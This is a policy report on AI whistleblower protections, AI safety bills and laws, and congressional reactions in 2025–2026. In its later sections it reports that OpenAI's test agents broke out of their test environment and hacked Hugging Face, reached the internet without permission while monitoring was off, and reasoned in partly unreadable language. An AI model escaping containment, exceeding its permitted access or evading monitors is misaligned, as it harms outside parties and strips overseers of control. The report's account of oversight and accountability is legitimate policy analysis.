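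Some people thought the officials had given away too much. Musk's lawyer said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal and promised to keep fighting it in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

### The terms in practice, 2026

The best public evidence that the safety committee does anything is the sworn testimony of its chair, Kolter, at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. The company's records could confirm his account. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed the testimony in a September review but noted that the dates and reasons for the delays were not public.

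The same review is much more critical of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that July. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on 27 June, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The company also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on the evaluations involved. Deciding whether to stop a dangerous test is a safety decision, so the rule of October 2025 should have applied. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the company.

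The group also complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked there, on 9 September. That was about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

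OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public, which would bring in many more shareholders with no interest in the mission. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that by June 2026 the company had filed confidentially for the sale, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection. The Not For Private Gain group wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive the sale.

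Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It also drew up a lawsuit against both the nonprofit and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The title page cites California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which Bonta could have used against any company, but not the charity law behind the October terms.

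## Bills and laws that followed the 2024 testimony and letters

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used existing powers to review OpenAI's restructuring, but most of the insiders who spoke up in 2024 had wanted new laws. By the end of 2025, senators had introduced two federal bills, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. California had enacted SB 53 and New York had enacted the RAISE Act, both of which are laws on frontier developers. All four measures address problems that insiders had described to lawmakers, but it is less clear whether the insiders influenced them.

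### How to tell influence from sequence

Four signs can suggest that a witness influenced a bill. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The bill came after the testimony.
2. The bill's sponsor attended the hearing.
3. The sponsor, or an official analysis of the bill, cites the witness.
4. The text adopts a specific recommendation that the witness made.

A bill's timing is very weak evidence that the testimony influenced it, because American legislators introduced many AI bills in 2025, all of them after the Senate hearing of September 2024. A sponsor who attended the hearing at least had the chance to be persuaded. A citation of the testimony is better evidence, although politicians also quote witnesses to support decisions they have already made. The best evidence is a match between a witness's recommendation and the bill's text, but only if few other people were making the recommendation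 and it was more specific than "protect whistleblowers", which is too general to trace to anyone.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, has a well-documented link to the Right to Warn letter. An Assembly committee quoted the letter in its analysis of the bill, and legislators then expanded the bill's whistleblower protections on the committee's recommendation, as The Markup reported.

Political scientists know more about who testifies than about what testimony achieves. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You (2023) assembled records of more than 74,000 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees seek information from outsiders and which outsiders they choose, but they did not measure whether testimony changed bills. In a 2007 study of testimony on a sample of policy proposals, Paul Burstein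 and Elizabeth Hirsh found that the information witnesses gave was associated with whether Congress enacted a proposal. However, committees may arrange more persuasive testimony for bills they already intend to pass.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had published their own framework for AI legislation a year before the 2024 hearing, and all four witnesses at the hearing wanted regulation. The senators' later bills were therefore likely to match some of what the witnesses wanted, even if the testimony changed nobody's mind.

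### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced this bill on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz) and two Republicans (Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing someone for reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. To be protected, the person would need only a reasonable belief that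 the problem existed.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with the authority to act. It would also protect people who testify in a congressional investigation, but not people who go to the press. Toner might not qualify, because the bill mentions employees and contractors but not directors.

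Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue the employer in federal court if the secretary had not decided the case within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into arbitration first. This would address much of what insiders had complained about to the SEC, because a company could no longer use a severance agreement to remove an employee's protection for reporting to the government.

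In the press release *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley said that too many AI workers felt they could not speak up about problems they saw. Coons said he had long worried that companies knew much more about the risks of their products than regulators did, which was also a theme of the Right to Warn letter. The release does not mention the September 2024 hearing or any of its witnesses. Grassley was not among the senators who questioned them, although Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn were. For background, the release cites Grassley's own 2024 letter to Altman about OpenAI's agreements with its staff.

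That letter drew partly on the SEC complaint. Grassley's office had received the insiders' letter to the SEC, and he had based one of his questions to OpenAI on it. The press release also quotes Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, whose law firm had represented those insiders. He said the bill "answers the call" for protection of AI workers. These links are good evidence that the anonymous insiders behind the complaint influenced Grassley. There is much less evidence that the Senate witnesses did.

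Saunders had told the senators that protections should apply to a suspected "harm or risk imposed on society" as well as to a suspected violation of law, and the bill covers both. Much of its wording, however, predates his testimony. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Grassley helped to write, already protected federal employees who reported a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The double back pay and the time limits for going to court closely follow the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which protects people who report to the SEC. The bill takes its procedure for complaints to the Secretary of Labor from a law that protects aviation workers. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that other laws against retaliation also let people report in good faith without proving that anyone broke the law.

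The clause on stolen AI is the more interesting match with the testimony, because general whistleblower laws contain nothing so specific. Saunders had testified that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4, and under this bill any of them could have reported the weakness to Congress. But he did not ask for such a clause. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also publicly claimed by then that OpenAI fired him partly for raising security concerns, so the drafters could have taken the idea from him.

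The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where it remained in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It does not appear to have become law by December.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their AI evaluation bill on 29 September 2025. In his office's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said that the risks of Big Tech's AI were growing "unchecked and underreported".

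The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would test whether a model might help an enemy build weapons, threaten critical infrastructure, escape human control or deceive the people in charge of it. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

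Under the bill, a company that took part in the tests and supplied what the department asked for could still release a model that did badly in them. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including possible standards and licensing rules. The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", which goes well beyond anything the four witnesses proposed.

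Hawley and Blumenthal, the bill's sponsors, ran the September 2024 hearing where Saunders asked for mandatory outside testing, and their bill would require something close to it. Saunders also praised the senators' earlier framework in that testimony, so on oversight and transparency they may have influenced him more than he influenced them. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing by the US AI Safety Institute before the hearing, which gave the senators a voluntary arrangement to build on. The testimony probably encouraged the senators to continue, but no public evidence shows that it gave them the idea.

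The bill contains no protection for whistleblowers, which is surprising because Toner had explained the gap in existing law to Blumenthal, who called it "a very important point" (Hendrix). Hawley was already a sponsor of Grassley's bill, so this bill's sponsors may have seen no need to repeat its protections, but Blumenthal was not one of the original sponsors of Grassley's bill.

The Senate referred the Risk Evaluation Act to its Commerce Committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no further action as of June 2026, and the bill does not seem to have become law by December.

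### Whom California's SB 53 protects

Newsom signed SB 53 on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, and the California law took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer largely decides what to promise, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if it breaks a promise or makes a materially misleading statement about keeping it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

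The whistleblower section gives different people very different rights:

| Person | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| An employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law forbids it; any breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another such employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
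| Any other employee | A violation of law, including SB 53, under California's older labour law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
| A contractor, adviser or board member | Nothing under SB 53 | Nobody |
| A former employee | SB 53 does not mention them | SB 53 does not mention them |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. Risks from lawful federal government activity do not count.

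It is unclear whether SB 53 protects former employees. It bans contracts that prevent "a covered employee" from making a report, so someone who signed such a contract while working in a safety role might argue that it was never valid. But SB 53 does not name former employees, as Grassley's bill does. Saunders might have counted as a safety employee at OpenAI, but he testified seven months after he left. He also testified to a legislature, and SB 53 does not list legislatures among the bodies to which safety employees may report a danger that breaks no law. A Senate subcommittee might count as "a federal authority", but a committee of California's legislature would not.

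The attorney general may pass employees' reports on to the Legislature or the governor, and must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many employees have used the law.

Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI shows how SB 53 might work. A developer's framework must now describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft, including by its own staff. If the company failed to follow that description, any employee could report a violation of law. If the company committed to very little in its framework, the same weakness might break no rule, and only a safety employee who reasonably believed it created a catastrophic danger could safely report it.

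California's AI safety law protects certain employees who report a danger before any harm occurs. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that employees are mostly protected only after someone has been hurt, but the law's text does not support this. Several definitions of a "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but that term determines which employees have special protection, not when they may report. Those employees also need only reasonable cause for their belief. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that they would have to "demonstrably prove" how much damage a risk would cause, which is a much higher standard. Wiener correctly told the newspaper that the law protects warnings given "before or after" harm. The newspaper's complaint that few people qualify for protection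 is much stronger.

### What shaped SB 53

SB 53 began mainly as a whistleblower bill. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in April 2025, its only other part was a plan for a public computing cluster. The bill protected all employees of the developers it covered. The committee had received no timely opposition. The bill's three sponsors made almost the same argument as the Right to Warn letter about dangers that involve no lawbreaking, but neither their statement nor the committee's analysis names a former OpenAI employee.

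In other official documents, too, the credit goes to someone other than the former employees. The experts Newsom convened after the veto published their report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July that SB 53 "seeks to implement" the report's recommendations. The committee did cite Kokotajlo, but for a forecast of when AGI might arrive. In the final law, legislators credit the experts' report and "testimony from legislative hearings" before the California Legislature, not the U.S. Senate, with showing how far AI had advanced.

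The strongest argument that the insiders had influence is that SB 53 took an idea from SB 1047. Both protect some reports of dangers that break no law, and the clause in SB 1047 clearly drew partly on the Right to Warn letter. Saunders repeated the idea to the Senate only after California's legislature had passed SB 1047, so his testimony cannot have been the source of that clause. But the experts' report also recommended protecting whistleblowers, and Wiener could have relied on that alone for SB 53.

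Wiener told the Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about "a safety practice that may not violate the law". But the newspaper found similar protection in federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries and in California's law on health care. Those laws predate 2024 and cover more people than SB 53 does.

Company lobbying better explains what the final version of SB 53 lacks. According to the Public Press, the experts had wanted to protect contractors and third parties as well as all employees. The July version of the bill protected every employee and some outside firms working on catastrophic risk, but amendments in early September limited the new rights to safety staff. Legislators also dropped the yearly outside audits that the Assembly committee had wanted to start in 2030. They did broaden the definition of catastrophic risk, lowering the threshold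 from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. He said that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might misuse it. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked to TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet opposed it unless legislators made further changes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that OpenAI opposed the bill and asked for a national policy instead. Encode also told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

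Nobody has said publicly who asked for the narrower definition. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not remember the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Assembly committee held another hearing on 11 September because the bill had changed so much, but it heard only two witnesses on each side, for two minutes each (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)).

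In 2024, David Evan Harris told the U.S. Senate that lobbyists weaken bills at the last minute. This may well have happened to SB 53 a year later. Of all the 2024 testimony, his warning best describes what happened to the bill, although legislators did not manage to act on it.

### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

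Lobbying affected this law too. The Public Press, citing City & State New York, reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged Hochul to align the act with SB 53. She sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with wording "nearly verbatim from California SB 53". According to the newspaper, Gounardes and Bores resisted and kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability. Former employees do not appear in its account of the negotiations.

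New York relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers, and that law is considerably broader than SB 53. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects people who tell a public body, including Congress or a state legislature, about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Workers have had these rights since 2022, two years before the Right to Warn letter. On paper, a former employee of an AI company in New York who testified about a danger that broke no law would be safer than one in California.

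Both states' AI laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the U.S. attorney general to challenge state AI regulations in court.

### Saunders's recommendations, one by one

Saunders made his recommendations partly in his written testimony and partly in answer to questions. The table compares them with the two federal bills and SB 53.

| Recommendation | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | SB 53 |
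|---|---|---|---|
| A clear point of contact in government | No: it lists several kinds of official but gives none of them the job | No | Partly: employees can use the attorney general's existing hotline |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Yes, including former employees and contractors | No | Partly: the new rights are for safety staff only |
| Protection when a danger breaks no law | Yes | No | Partly: catastrophic risks only |
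| Outside testing before release | No | Yes, by the Energy Department, with independent assessments where feasible | No: companies only have to describe how they use outside testers |
| Outside testing after release | No | Possible, but not explicitly required | No |
| Sharing of test results | No | Partly: with the developer and, in summary, with Congress | Partly: companies publish summaries of their own assessments |
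| An independent oversight organisation | No | Partly: a programme inside an existing department | No |
| Mandatory transparency | No | To the government only | Yes, with redactions |
| Stricter requirements once tests find a dangerous capability | No | No, though the department must propose standards | Partly: each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards |
| A role for the public and scientists in decisions about risk | No | No | Very little: the state must consider academics' views when it reviews the law's definitions |

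New York's act would add another yes for transparency and, with its new office, a partial match for oversight.

Most of these recommendations appear in later bills or laws, but that is weak evidence of Saunders's own influence, because the ones lawmakers adopted most fully were also the most common. Toner had also asked for transparency rules and independent audits, and both she and Mitchell had asked for whistleblower protection, as Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) recorded.

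None of the four bills created the point of contact that Saunders and Mitchell had wanted for employees. Saunders wanted employees to know which official to approach, and wanted that official to understand AI and have some power to act. Mitchell wanted an agency that a worried employee could call for advice. Such an office would have been much better evidence of their influence, because few others were asking for one and a bill that created it would probably have owed something to them. California's hotline comes closest, but it existed before SB 53 and takes calls about every kind of company.

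Saunders also attached the four Right to Warn principles to his testimony. SB 53 partly meets the request for an anonymous way to raise concerns. It requires large developers to provide an internal channel for safety staff, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and show the reports to directors every quarter. The signatories also wanted to be free to take their concerns to the public, but none of the four bills and laws protects an employee who does that.

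## Congress and insiders' warnings in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote in a post on X that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Although this was not congressional testimony, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. They already had another reason to worry, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

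### Coxon's post and the answers from inside Anthropic

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months and gave up his equity, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). He had previously worked at OpenAI. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that he spent three years at the two companies, all in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He accused both companies of racing ahead without acting responsibly and said he was leaving the industry. The following month he testified to the New York City Council.

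His best-known claim was about what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, called him "correct" and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, who also worked there, wrote that it could happen in the next few years. They posted as individuals, so their words did not commit the company, but they used their own names, unlike the current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter.

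Toner and Saunders had already given senators similar warnings under oath in 2024. The replies from Anthropic's staff made it hard to dismiss Coxon as an eccentric, but they did not make the forecast more likely to be right, since people who work closely together often share the same assumptions.

The News International reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than the people building them. This claim is more useful to a legislator than a probability of extinction, because a committee could ask Anthropic for its plan and show the answer to outside experts.

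### What members of Congress proposed

Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it drew in lawmakers who rarely took a forceful part in AI debates. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

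One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly because it would save other members' staff from learning about AI.

The table lists the main federal proposals in mid-September, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and other news reports described them.

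| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products | Under negotiation; text not released |
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced models | Introduced in 2025 |
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced |
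| Representatives Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced |
| Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced |

Congressional leaders showed much less urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Its speaker, Republican Mike Johnson, said the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would end America's lead over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over AI companies.

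### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill

The News International credited Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same legislation: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. All three were working on one bill, and Cruz named the other two on the television programme *The View* that week. But their cooperation cannot have begun entirely with the post. By late July Thune had already spent some time on the bill, as he told Reuters, and aides told Roll Call that it built on one he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

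Cruz is the most surprising of the three, because he had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI and had lost a Senate vote on it by 99 to 1. But his involvement looks less like a change of mind given that the measure could still get him some of what he wanted. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that part of the measure under discussion would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

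Rozen's sources, a Senate aide and a lobbyist, said the senators were debating a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It was not clear what would count as reasonable. The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block the release of a model it thought unsafe, and companies could challenge such a decision in court. A power to block releases would go further than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would not block a model for doing badly in its tests.

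At first the bill seemed to be moving quickly. Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. On 15 September Thune was already less confident, telling reporters that he would see whether it "gets any traction". Two weeks later the talks had stalled. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree on the text and that his committee could not take up the bill before the election. The earliest opportunity would be the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress in January.

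The Democrats then won both chambers. By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules for AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026). The three senators do not appear to have introduced their bill by early December. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Grassley's bill to protect AI whistleblowers will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the session ends in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

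### The post, the hearings and the summer's incidents

Coxon's post prompted more members of Congress to speak up, and faster, than the Senate hearing of September 2024 did. The two senators who ran that hearing took a year to introduce their testing bill. The post had more than 100 million views within days, and members who had been little involved in the issue had to say what they thought about it.

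But members of Congress had already begun to act before he posted. On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee said they had jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on the breach, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). A week later Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members in demanding more information from the company, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). On the same day he and 18 members asked Johnson to hold open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).

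Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 is a rough comparison. Like Coxon, he was a safety-minded researcher who quit a leading company and explained why on X, though he was far more senior. Five senators followed up on his complaints two months later with a letter of questions. Nothing like the Hugging Face breach had happened by then. The incidents of summer 2026 probably explain much of the difference in Congress's response, because they gave members an example of the loss of control that researchers had been warning about. By 2026, AI was also much more capable, Coxon's colleagues had backed him publicly, and the industry itself was asking for rules. OpenAI said the day after his post that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and by the following Monday the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had called for a slower pace.

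The insiders' warnings gave Hawley a reason to care about the breach at OpenAI, but his case against the company came from evidence about the breach itself. In the week of Coxon's post, reporters learned that Hawley, who by then chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, had written to Altman about the breach. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes his reference to "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", but the rest of what it quotes is about OpenAI's conduct. Hawley listed what the company had known in May, June and July, and alleged that it had let its evaluations continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving.

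On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Encode wrote to Senate leaders, urging a strong response to the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". The letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further. The signatories also said that whistleblower protections deserved attention, but did not include them in their minimum demands.

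So far neither the post nor the incidents have produced a federal law. The White House instead arranged an accord with AI developers in late September, which Trump called "morally binding". One of its four commitments was for each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by two people who help AI whistleblowers and a former frontier lab researcher. Officials cannot enforce the accord, just as they could not enforce the companies' earlier voluntary promises.

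### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear. A subpoena would have required him to attend. Altman had testified voluntarily to senators in May 2023, when he described OpenAI's safety testing in reassuring terms. This hearing would have been an obvious place to ask him about that description again.

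Five witnesses did testify:

- Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the breach
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company
- Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project and a former OpenAI researcher

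Kokotajlo was the only former insider, but he had left OpenAI more than two years before the breach and could not give a first-hand account of it. He spoke as a forecaster and warned that companies might put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision. Painter, whose organisation had seen some of OpenAI's records, gave the most detailed account of the breach.

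At the 2024 hearing, senators had to rely on witnesses' memories of how OpenAI worked, without internal documents. In 2026 they could question someone who had examined records of a specific failure, although METR could see only what OpenAI chose to show it. Casar complained in September that the outside investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output and could examine only material from 26 June to 13 July. An employee is not limited to those dates and may know about earlier incidents that the company has not disclosed. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents involving AI agents might never become public.

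Much of the discussion was about who should pay for the damage. Hawley thought developers should be liable, or "in layman's terms", "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm answered that existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive practices might cover some cases. He told Tech Policy Press that relying on them would produce confusing case law, and that he would prefer a clearer new law. He urged senators to consider making companies strictly liable, meaning responsible even if they were not careless, when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. He said criminal law is a poor fit because it usually requires proof of human intent.

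Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and better monitoring. He also wanted companies to make sure people could still read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not fully understand. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

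The senators disagreed about China, much as they had for years. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Gallego doubted that a government with tight control of the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers at about the time of the hearing. Koch and his co-authors date the firings to two days after Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord.

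Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni described their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak, who studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, was METR's technical contact during its investigation. Balesni worked on the same subject and on tests for misaligned behaviour. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

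OpenAI defended firing the three AI safety researchers (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had also assessed the Hugging Face breach.

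The researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say their contact with outside groups was part of their jobs, and that they were not the source of a leak to the press. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

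The public cannot yet tell who is right. OpenAI has not published evidence of what it says they mishandled, and if Signal deleted the messages, the best evidence may be gone. Many people use disappearing messages routinely, so turning them on does not prove that anyone shared a secret, though it looks suspicious to an employer. The two accounts also use different words, and a company might regard something as sensitive that its staff did not think confidential, especially if the rules for talking to outside evaluators were unclear. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that conduct their employer had considered normal a month earlier was now a reason for dismissal, and that this would leave everyone guessing "where the line is".

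California's SB 53 would probably not have helped them, because a private research group is not one of the bodies that safety staff can report to under the law. In any case, the three describe their conversations as ordinary safety work, not whistleblowing, and no whistleblower law is designed to protect such work.

### Casar's letters and OpenAI's replies

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. It was at least Casar's third letter to OpenAI since the breach, and the earlier exchange had already left him dissatisfied.

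OpenAI had replied to his August questions on 31 August. It referred him to its own blog post and a conference presentation, to the assessments by METR and Redwood, and to technical reports by Hugging Face and another company, JFrog. Casar called this insufficient two days later and listed questions that OpenAI had not answered. Among them were:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
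- whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as the press had reported;
- what level of risk OpenAI had assigned to the models under its Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began;
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident;
- whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it could guarantee that nothing similar would happen again.

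The question about the Preparedness Framework is the most direct test of a safety commitment, because OpenAI had published the policy and a dated record of how it classified the models would show whether the company had followed it. Casar sent a similar complaint to Anthropic, and his office said he wanted both companies to respond by 15 September.

The October letter has 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes several of them. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. According to the letter, OpenAI had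 already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place.

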